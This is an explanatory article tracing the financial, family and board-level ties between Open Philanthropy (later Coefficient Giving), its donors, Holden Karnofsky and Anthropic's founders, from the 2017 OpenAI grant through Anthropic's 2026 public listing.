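# Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic: Dustin Moskovitz, Holden Karnofsky and the Amodeis

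## 2016 to 2020: Open Philanthropy, the OpenAI grant and the first disclosures

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the largest funders of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic is an AI company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

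Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky both connect Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). The ties predate Anthropic and first became public in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked.

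### Who pays and who decides

Mathews and Goldman date Open Philanthropy's founding to 2017, but the history in Open Philanthropy's *About Us* starts earlier. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, in 2007. Tuna and Moskovitz founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and the two organisations started a joint project called GiveWell Labs that year. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, still inside GiveWell. It legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, according to *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky, 2017). Karnofsky had by then worked with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation for six years.

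Unusually for a foundation, Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy, which describes itself as Good Ventures' "outsourced foundation staff". Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, senior "decisionmakers" approve or refuse them, and a separate legal entity awards the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page in 2025, that entity was most often the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes. Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of the grants and also cover the operating costs.

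Open Philanthropy, the adviser, and Good Ventures, the donor, are formally separate, but their boards overlap. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at an investment firm, as the foundation's three board members. Tuna and Moskovitz, who are a couple, also belong to the board that governs Open Philanthropy's staff.

When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky was its executive director and also co-executive director of GiveWell. He gave up the GiveWell job when the two organizations separated in June 2017, but he stayed on GiveWell's board and joined Open Philanthropy's new Board of Managers with Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger. An older staff page, preserved in the LittleSis database entry *Open Philanthropy Project and Dustin Moskovitz have/had a generic relationship*, also lists him on the board of the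 affiliated research nonprofit.

The new organisation was a limited liability company, not a charity. Karnofsky explained the choice by saying that a company could recommend investments and political contributions more freely than a private foundation. The new company would no longer file nonprofit tax forms, although the bodies that made the grants would continue to file theirs.

### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

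A conflict of interest is a personal or financial interest that could sway someone's judgment in a role where others rely on that judgment. The conflict exists whether or not the interest affects their judgment, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of acting badly.

The three usual remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, recusal and divestment. Disclosure means telling the people affected, after which the person with the conflict may still take part in the decision. Recusal means staying out of the decision. GiveWell did this in April 2017, when its directors approved Open Philanthropy's separation in a vote that excluded those with a stake in both organisations. Divestment means giving up the interest itself, for instance by selling shares. It works for financial interests but hardly at all for relationships, such as family ties.

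Open Philanthropy publishes a summary of its written conflict-of-interest policy. The version described here dates from 2025 and may not match the rules that applied to the OpenAI grant, since the organisation revises the policy from time to time and in March 2017 was still legally part of GiveWell, presumably under GiveWell's rules. In the summary, Open Philanthropy defines a conflict as an "actual or perceived" one between a person's private interests and official duties, so an employee who feels sure of being fair still has something to report if others could perceive a conflict. Its examples of lasting conflicts include an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee and an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

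The procedure for grants starts with the grant investigator, the employee who examines a proposal. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews it, consulting the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and marks the conflicts serious enough to require action.

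How a conflict is handled depends on how strong it is, whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and how large the risk of bias or apparent unfairness seems. In milder cases, the conflicted employee stays on the grant and tells the other people who must approve it about the conflict. The legal team can also require an independent reviewer or full recusal. At the start of each investigation, the employee must make sure that their manager and any other approvers know of the conflict. Reporting too much never counts against an employee's performance, but failing to report a conflict can.

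Those measures do not include divestment. Open Philanthropy forbids employees to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on inside information, but these bans do not require them to sell investments they already hold. The summary applies to "team members" and contains no rule about the donors' own investments.

### What changed in August 2017

Open Philanthropy used to publish some of these disclosures at the end of its grant write-ups. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* states that this generally stopped in August 2017 and that staff have since disclosed relationships internally, to the people who approve grants. Vipul Naik, who follows the organisation, supports the date in a list of his own posts about it, which includes one on the change from 30 August 2017.

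Open Philanthropy also removed most of the disclosures it had already published. It left a few where people had already discussed the relationship publicly or where readers needed to know about it to understand the basic case for a grant. It cited the privacy of its staff and grantees, and a changed view of what was important to publish. It kept the option of disclosing a relationship where that would help others learn from its work.

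The change continued a retreat from detailed disclosure that had begun a year earlier, in September 2016, when Open Philanthropy announced that it would no longer publish detailed write-ups of its grants by default. Yet in June 2017, when Karnofsky announced the separation from GiveWell, he promised to maintain the commitment to openness and publish write-ups on many grants.

Open Philanthropy defends allowing such ties by arguing that its investigators know their fields well, and so sometimes know the people in them. It believes that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would make it miss some of its best opportunities. That is a fair argument against automatic refusal, and it was probably a strong one in AI safety, which was a very small field in 2017. It is a weaker argument for keeping the ties private. An outsider who finds no disclosure for a grant made after August 2017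 cannot tell whether there was no relationship or Open Philanthropy decided not to publish it.

### The OpenAI grant

The write-up of the OpenAI grant kept its disclosures. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old, $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Alongside the grant, and perhaps in return for it, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

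The write-up of the OpenAI grant ends with a two-sentence section disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy openly wanted influence from the grant more than research. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought a few industrial laboratories might come to matter more than any group that worked only on reducing risk, especially if AI able to transform society arrived within 20 years. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, the two leading candidates. A seat inside one of them would let it promote safety work there, build relationships with top researchers and respond to events that nobody could plan for ten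 years ahead. It also thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values, though it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. OpenAI had other substantial sources of money, so Open Philanthropy did not worry about making it dependent on the grant.

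Two parts of Open Philanthropy's reasoning matter more for the conflict of interest than the shared address does. It based its ranking of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its technical advisors again while weighing the grant. At least two of those advisors worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not report whether the views came from them, or whether anyone discounted what they said about their own employer. It also counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs, which it had to disclose at the end of the document, as a point in the grant's favour because it expected them to help communication.

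Open Philanthropy's account of how it reached the decision mentions no recusal or independent reviewer, though there may have been one or the other. Disclosure is the only remedy on record. Divestment would not have helped, because OpenAI was a nonprofit and neither Karnofsky nor Dario Amodei could own shares in it. The private interests at stake were a job, a friendship and a future brother-in-law's standing with his employer.

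### What the critics made of it

The size of the OpenAI grant drew comment at once. It paid eight times as much per year as the grant Open Philanthropy made in October 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit devoted to AI risk. That grant was $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

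In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), an early critic, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined and had "bought" the seat. OpenAI's founders had spoken of a billion dollars, so $30 million was only about 3 per cent of that. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI gave up a board seat for so little money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement, since the best-known funder of AI safety would now publicly support a company that was building powerful AI.

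Readers answered Hoffman in the comments. One doubted that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it already had famous founders, full funding and its pick of researchers. Another pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have the billion dollars it had been pledged, so $30 million might be a large share of what it could spend. Hoffman replied that if the money was significant, then a safety funder had helped to scale up an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger. That is a problem only for someone who shares his belief. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to become important with or without its help, and wanted to be involved in its decisions.

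Hoffman's argument does not depend on the shared house or the engagement. The harsher reading does: Karnofsky's organisation gave $30 million to the employer of his housemates, one of them his fiancée's brother, and Karnofsky gained a seat on the board. These facts are accurate, and most come from Open Philanthropy's own disclosure, but they do not show that the friendships caused the grant. The stated reasons fit what Open Philanthropy was already saying about AI, and a funder with no friends at OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion. However, the people best placed to judge OpenAI for Open Philanthropy were friends and employees of OpenAI, and an independent review, if there was one, never became public. The disclosure gave readers reason to be suspicious, but not enough information to tell whether the friendships had influenced the grant.

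Other funders have stricter rules about board seats. At the Gates Foundation, for example, a program officer may not both manage a grant and sit on the recipient's board. A vote on OpenAI's board was a large part of the point of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, but Open Philanthropy has since moved some way towards the Gates Foundation's position. Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* generally discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they consider attending as non-voting observers instead.

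### Leaving OpenAI

The conflict of interest grew after the grant. Karnofsky, one of the OpenAI directors charged with overseeing safety and governance, married Daniela Amodei. She also went to work at OpenAI, where her brother Dario became vice president of research.

On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's departure and said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. This project became Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished them well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship". Mathews and Goldman write that Daniela Amodei also left in late 2020, and that the group left partly because they worried OpenAI was becoming too commercial.

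Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board for most of another year. John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages, dates his resignation to autumn 2021. It reports that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start a competitor. Loeber found no press release or exact date, but OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November. So for about nine months, an OpenAI director was married to a founder of Anthropic. There is no public record of how he handled board business involving Anthropic during that time.

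Resigning was stricter than recusal, and may have been the only adequate course for a board of this kind. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, doubted in Fortune (2023) that directors with similar conflicts at AI companies could resolve them by stepping out of particular briefings or votes, because AI questions affect "every aspect of operations and strategy". A director who recused himself from all of these would have few board decisions left to take part in.

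Open Philanthropy kept some connection to the board. On 8 September OpenAI (2021) had appointed Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Loeber, who took Karnofsky's seat to be permanent, guesses that Karnofsky picked her to take it over. Open Philanthropy's write-up gave no term for the seat. A reader who replied to Loeber said that the arrangement was for three years and had long expired by then, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced her on the board.

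## 2021 to 2024: Moskovitz invests in Anthropic and Karnofsky declares his interest

Anthropic raised its first large round of outside investment, a $124 million Series A, while Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety work, led the round, which Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May. Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several others also invested. AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) that at least nine more people had followed Dario and Daniela Amodei from OpenAI.

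### A personal investment

Anthropic did not announce how much each investor had paid, or whether any of them would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), calls Moskovitz a "major investor" in the round but does not say how much he invested. His stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, but that does not show what he paid in 2021.

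Moskovitz invested as an individual, and Anthropic's list of investors includes him but not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Unlike the 2017 grant to OpenAI, the Series A investment made him a part-owner of an AI company. At the same time, he remained the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which pays people to study the dangers of such companies and propose rules for them.

Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked for senators who were preparing AI legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director answered that the fellowships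 served no particular policy goals and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in government licences for advanced AI that only a few leading companies could cope with. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and argued that such rules would fall hardest on the biggest companies. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition weakens the simplest form of the charge of financial motive, since an investor who wanted to enrich Anthropic would be unlikely to choose a rule that one of its founders opposed.

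Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to deal with the safety and security problems of powerful AI. He kept the shares for the time being, but promised that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". If he kept that promise, the investment would not make him richer, but he would still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because a bigger return would mean more money for the causes he cares about.

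Some people in the AI safety community thought that Moskovitz and Tallinn should not have invested. They argued that two well-known funders of safety work had made it seem that people worried about AI could join Anthropic with a clear conscience. Hoffman had made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2017. Tallinn has replied that Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that he thinks the founders wanted to keep venture capitalists' profit motive out of their early strategy. He conceded that he had hesitated over seeming to approve of the company.

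### The leave of absence

Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic came through his wife. In February 2023, while running Open Philanthropy jointly with Alexander Berger, he published *What AI companies can do today to help* on his blog, Cold Takes. In it, he advised the leading AI companies to put more into safety research and security, avoid hype, and appoint boards that could put humanity ahead of profit. He disclosed in a footnote that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and had equity in both. He added that more than one company had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but he declined to name any.

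On 23 February, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would step back for about three months to work directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, which are written expectations that AI companies would not build or release systems that a systematic evaluation had found too dangerous. Companies would hold themselves to these standards at first, and governments might enforce them later. Berger would run Open Philanthropy alone. Moskovitz commented that he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved".

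Under the plan, Karnofsky would help write rules for an industry in which his wife was an executive and a shareholder. A commenter called Ofer raised this the next day, noting that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most relationship disclosures in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership, and asking how he would handle conflicts in future. Ofer warned that companies could easily design self-regulation to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a conflict of interest would influence such decisions "mostly via biases and self-deception, rather than via conscious reasoning". Another commenter asked how much of her equity Karnofsky's wife had legally pledged to charity.

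Karnofsky answered both on 22 March. His wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He often disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings if he was not sure the other person knew about it. He said he might only advise on standards, with no formal powers, or might decide that the conflict ruled out this kind of work altogether. He also expected much of the advice on standards to come from AI company employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, and did not think they could be excluded.

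That last point is partly fair. But everyone knows whose side a company's employee is on, while Karnofsky came to these conversations from an independent funder, and some of the people he spoke to might one day want a grant from it. His answer also didn't resolve Ofer's main objection. Someone can disclose a conflict at the start of every meeting and still give biased advice that he sincerely believes is fair. His listeners know to be careful, but not which parts of the advice to discount, or by how much. The pledge also left Karnofsky's household a fifth of the Anthropic shares and all of the OpenAI ones, and his wife could still change her mind about the rest.

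### How much equity

In June 2023, Karnofsky published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, which included the option of helping a careful AI company stay among the leaders. He called this the "trickiest and highest-downside" item on his list, but thought it was plausibly a good one in many cases. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and asked readers not to "assume things about my takes on specific AI labs due to this".

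That request annoyed some people. A commenter called Sol3:2 asked how much of Anthropic Daniela and Dario Amodei owned, and wrote that the prospect of a family fortune in the billions "would certainly affect my takes". A second commenter, finnhambly, read the disclosure as a claim that Karnofsky could judge AI companies neutrally. A third defended Karnofsky, saying that anyone who saw bias in the post should point it out so that he could respond.

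Karnofsky replied that he had wanted to stop people from inferring from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on some question or endorsed taking a job there, a mistake people had made more than once. He had not meant to claim that the conflict left his views unaffected. He edited the post to mention his wife's equity in both companies, but he did not plan to disclose the amount and did not think readers needed it.

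The commenter Sol3:2 strongly disagreed, writing that a billion dollars or two would probably not sway a man who already had a large say over much bigger sums, but tens of billions might, even if he planned to give the money away, because giving it away is also a form of power. This is a good argument for disclosing at least a rough size. Nobody could know in 2023 what shares in a private company would be worth, but readers could have made their own estimate from a percentage. But the shares belonged to Karnofsky's wife, who had her own claim to privacy, and even with an exact figure, readers could not have known how far it had moved his judgment.

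### A pause and a compromise

In July 2023 Karnofsky stepped down permanently as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and became its Director of AI Strategy. He had thought about joining or starting another organisation, but he wrote in the announcement that Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety, at least for the time being.

Karnofsky opened another post, *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". The post discussed responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to pausing if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. Anthropic had recently adopted one. Karnofsky had spent months promoting such policies, and people had asked him whether he would prefer an outright pause in AI development. He answered, "If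 it were all up to me, the world would pause now". But he feared that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one, with research moving to other countries or a burst of very fast progress once the pause ended. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views of the risk could support. He added that regulation would also be necessary, and should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own policies.

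One reader, Greg Colbourn, agreed with the first half of the post and wondered how far the conflict of interest explained the second. A pause would have stopped Anthropic's main business, whereas a scaling policy let the company continue until its own tests showed a danger. If Karnofsky had an unconscious bias, it would probably affect this sort of judgment, about which of two imperfect measures is worth a campaign. But someone with no stake in Anthropic could doubt a partial pause for the same reasons he gave, so the post alone doesn't show whether he was biased.

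Colbourn also wrote that Karnofsky had "a huge amount of clout" over where hundreds of millions of Open Philanthropy's dollars went. Karnofsky later said that he had no longer been much involved in grantmaking, and that he left because of confusion about this.

### The move to Carnegie

On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Berger (2024) announced the move the same day in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, wrote that he wanted to clear up any doubt about his part in Open Philanthropy's grants, especially because his wife was president of a major AI company. At Carnegie he would study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how to spot them early,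 and what protections they required. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, "at least for the time being".

Adam Scholl, a commenter, thought the move made things worse because a conflict of interest was more alarming in someone who influenced national policy. He wrote that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky was doing anything about the conflict, such as selling the equity.

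Karnofsky replied two weeks later that his wife did not currently plan to sell or donate all of her equity. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. Even without the shares, he said, he could not claim to be impartial about a company whose president he was married to. He had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", and readers would have to decide how to weigh it. He added that his new job gave him no authority over grants, only his time and his ability to make arguments.

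Karnofsky was right that selling the shares would not have made him impartial, since a pause would still have hurt his wife's company. But after a sale, a pause would no longer have cost his household a great deal of money.

Karnofsky also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. He did not expect this to reassure everyone, and it might not for two reasons. First, Raji argued, in discussing licences, that some rules protect the companies already in the lead. Second, a shareholder can sincerely support rules that hurt his company and still settle for milder ones than he would have wanted without the shares.

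### Muehlhauser's board seat

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, and in 2023 he was also one of Anthropic's four directors, as Politico reported. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But his two jobs conflicted, because a director has duties to the company and his work at Open Philanthropy was to fund people who might want governments to restrict it.

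Muehlhauser resigned from Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic said in *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors* that he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser added that the board seat conflicted with that work, including Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

Several commenters found this hard to accept. One argued that if a director of Anthropic could not also advocate strong regulation, something was very wrong at Anthropic. Another did not see why the conflict was so serious, since Open Philanthropy funded little direct policy work and Anthropic favored most of what it did fund, such as research on testing AI models. Some thought he had kept the less important job, since Open Philanthropy could have found another grantmaker with similar views, but few people ever get a vote on the board of a leading AI company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had considered a similar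 seat worth a $30 million grant.

The doubts have some merit, but the overlap between what Open Philanthropy funded and what Anthropic wanted was also a reason for Muehlhauser to resign. While he held both jobs, outsiders could suspect that one organization was influencing the other. He may also have given up little by resigning, because the right to fill his seat was due to pass to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that July.

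### The first trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors. It was due to appoint three of the five by the end of 2024, with shareholders choosing the other two. The trustees are meant to defend the company's mission without depending on its profits. When Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023, a critic pointed out that all of them had some link to Open Philanthropy.

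| Trustee | Link to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founded a Georgetown University think tank almost entirely on its money; ran RAND, which received $15.5 million from it in 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Ran Evidence Action, a charity that had received more than $100 million from it |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Former managing director of GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew |
| Paul Christiano | Long-standing technical advisor; his wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked on its AI grants |
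| Zach Robinson | Worked there for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff |

The names are right, but some of the links are stronger than others. Bahl and Shah came from global health, and a grant to Evidence Action seems unlikely to make Bahl lenient towards an AI company. Christiano had much closer ties. He had shared a house with Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, and he now helped choose the board that supervised Amodei. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the think tank had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

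The criticism did not depend on any of the five trustees owning shares in Anthropic. They were supposed to be an outside check, but all of them had ties to Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an Anthropic investor and whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. In Anthropic's defence, it wanted trustees who took the risks of AI seriously, and in 2023 it would have struggled to find many who had never worked for Open Philanthropy or taken its money. The complaint persisted, and in 2025 *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, included the Trust in a list of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, the charitable movement to which Open Philanthropy is close.

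Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Under the Trust's rules, the three remaining trustees, Bahl, Shah and Robinson, would choose their replacements.

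## 2025 and 2026: Karnofsky joins Anthropic, the stake moves and the company goes public

Karnofsky stayed at Carnegie for about nine months. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which investors valued that month at $60 billion. The company did not announce the hiring, but he added the job to his LinkedIn profile. A spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman, who reported it on 13 February.

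Karnofsky's title, "member of technical staff", is vague, but he works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had promoted policies of this kind from outside the company since 2023 and now helps design one, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, his affiliate profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Karnofsky reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, so his wife does not manage him directly. That is a sensible precaution, but the separation is limited, because Kaplan co-founded Anthropic with Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law, who run the company. The marriage also complicates Karnofsky's work. A scaling policy is useful only if it can sometimes make the company delay a model, and a delay could cost his household a lot of money.

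Still, almost anyone in this job at Anthropic would probably own some of its shares, and the move made Karnofsky's position clearer in one way, because people who have heard about it now know which company employs him. Companies rarely announce hires below executive level, but this one was unusual because Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and used to run one of the largest funders of AI safety.

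Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, made the same move later in 2025 and explained it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he would help design Claude's character. He had agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there, but not for his other writing. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see his Anthropic shares lose value, though he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

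### The board seat and the new name

Karnofsky kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board when he left its staff in 2024, but Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* listed the members of two boards in April 2026, and he was on neither. Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger govern the company that employs the grantmakers, and Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Rakesh Mehta govern an affiliated research nonprofit. Some outdated reference pages still listed Karnofsky as a board member in 2026, which would mean that an Anthropic employee was helping to govern a major funder of AI safety.

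*Our Structure* gives no date for Karnofsky's departure from the board and no recusal rule for the time before it. He may have left before he joined Anthropic. If he did not, an Anthropic employee had a vote on the board for up to 15 months. Open Philanthropy's published conflict policy covers "team members", but it is unclear whether that included a board member who no longer worked there. Recusal would have been easier than at OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and a board member who stayed out of every AI decision could still have worked on those.

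Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that Berger changed the name to mark the organisation's new role as an adviser to many donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. The more it raises from other donors, the less it depends on a fortune that includes, or included, Anthropic shares. But Good Ventures is still its most important partner, and Tuna chairs both boards.

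### Where Moskovitz's stake went

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to their spokesman, Mike Levine, who had answered questions for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Levine declined to name the nonprofit. He spoke to The New York Times for an article published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reproduced the article's opening on the forum LessWrong in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

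Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an online reference entry, instead reports that the couple moved "a $500M portion" of the stake in November 2025. If that is right, they may still own the rest. Levine is the better source, because he speaks for the people who made the transfer, and the Times's account of the transfer covers the whole stake. The wiki's November date may just be the month of a press report.

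Tax filings have not settled who received the shares. The obvious candidate is the Good Ventures Foundation, whose tax year ends in June, so a gift in early 2025 would appear in its return for the year to June 2025. The latest return listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* is for the year before, when the foundation had assets of $7.94 billion. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, an entry in a database for grant seekers, draws on a later return and includes a figure of $10.1 billion, which is probably total assets. A rise of about $2 billion could include $500 million in Anthropic shares. But the foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 alone, and its investments also grow, so the total is not enough to show whether it received the shares.

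How much the public can find out about the stake depends on what kind of nonprofit received it. A private foundation such as Good Ventures has to list its stocks in its tax return, but the return of a charity that manages donor-advised funds does not show what each fund holds. Coefficient Giving recommends grants to both kinds of nonprofit, and to a public charity and a social welfare organisation that carry its name. The stake could be in any of these or elsewhere.

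The value of the stake is also uncertain. If it was worth $500 million when Anthropic was worth $60 billion, the couple owned about 0.83 per cent of the company. Fortune (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, which would make the same percentage worth about $8 billion. The true figure would be lower, because Anthropic issued new shares in between, diluting earlier investors' stakes. The May round alone, which raised $65 billion, would have reduced the $8 billion to about $7.5 billion. Anthropic then went public at $83 a share, about 41 per cent above the May price, which would raise the $8 billion estimate to about $11 billion before accounting for dilution.

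All this assumes that the $500 million was the stake's value in early 2025. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion. If the $500 million reflects that price, the couple owned only about 0.27 per cent, worth some $2.6 billion in May 2026. Longterm Wiki estimates a much larger stake, between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent. The Times wrote only that the stake would now be worth billions, which fits all these figures.

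### What the transfer changed

In 2023 Moskovitz could still have changed his mind about giving the returns away, but now he cannot, because a nonprofit may not return its assets to its donors. If the whole stake moved, the transfer was a real divestment in the sense that neither he nor Tuna can get richer from Anthropic's success. The accusation that he funds AI policy to enrich himself would then no longer hold.

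Moving the stake to a nonprofit may not have removed every reason for the couple to want Anthropic to do well. If the nonprofit still has the shares, its budget rises and falls with their price. At $8 billion, the stake would be worth about as much as everything the Good Ventures Foundation owned in June 2024. A law that halved Anthropic's value could cost the couple's causes $4 billion, and the couple would know this when deciding whether to fund the law's supporters. Wanting to protect money for charity is a more respectable motive than greed, but it could still sway a conscientious donor thinking of the lives that money could save.

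The nonprofit could remove this motive by selling the shares and investing in something else. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so, or whether Moskovitz and Tuna control how it spends its money, because they don't know which nonprofit it is. The secrecy may have a good reason, such as sparing the recipient many grant requests, but it means the public has to take the most important part of the remedy on trust.

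The Times also reported that Moskovitz had served as a non-voting board observer at Anthropic. Observers usually see much of what directors see, so for some time Open Philanthropy's main funder had both a stake in a leading AI company and an inside view of it.

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had posted similar worries on social media. An investor who cared only about the share price would hardly have said this on the first day of trading, so the stake had clearly not silenced him. However, Anthropic could keep its place among the leaders if every company slowed down together. Calling for a measure that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would have been a harder test of his independence.

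### What the share filing revealed

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The filing's ownership table showed that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had 241,408,940 shares on 30 September, or about 1.4 per cent of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Karnofsky had declined to say how much of Anthropic she owned when the commenter Sol3:2 asked him in 2023.

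That number includes about 264,500 stock options and restricted stock units belonging to her husband. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share later. At the offer price of $83, the whole holding was worth about $20 billion and Karnofsky's part about $22 million. Both figures are slightly too high because they don't subtract the exercise price of the options, which the table does not list. Karnofsky may also have more equity, since such tables leave out options and units that a person cannot turn into shares within 60 days.

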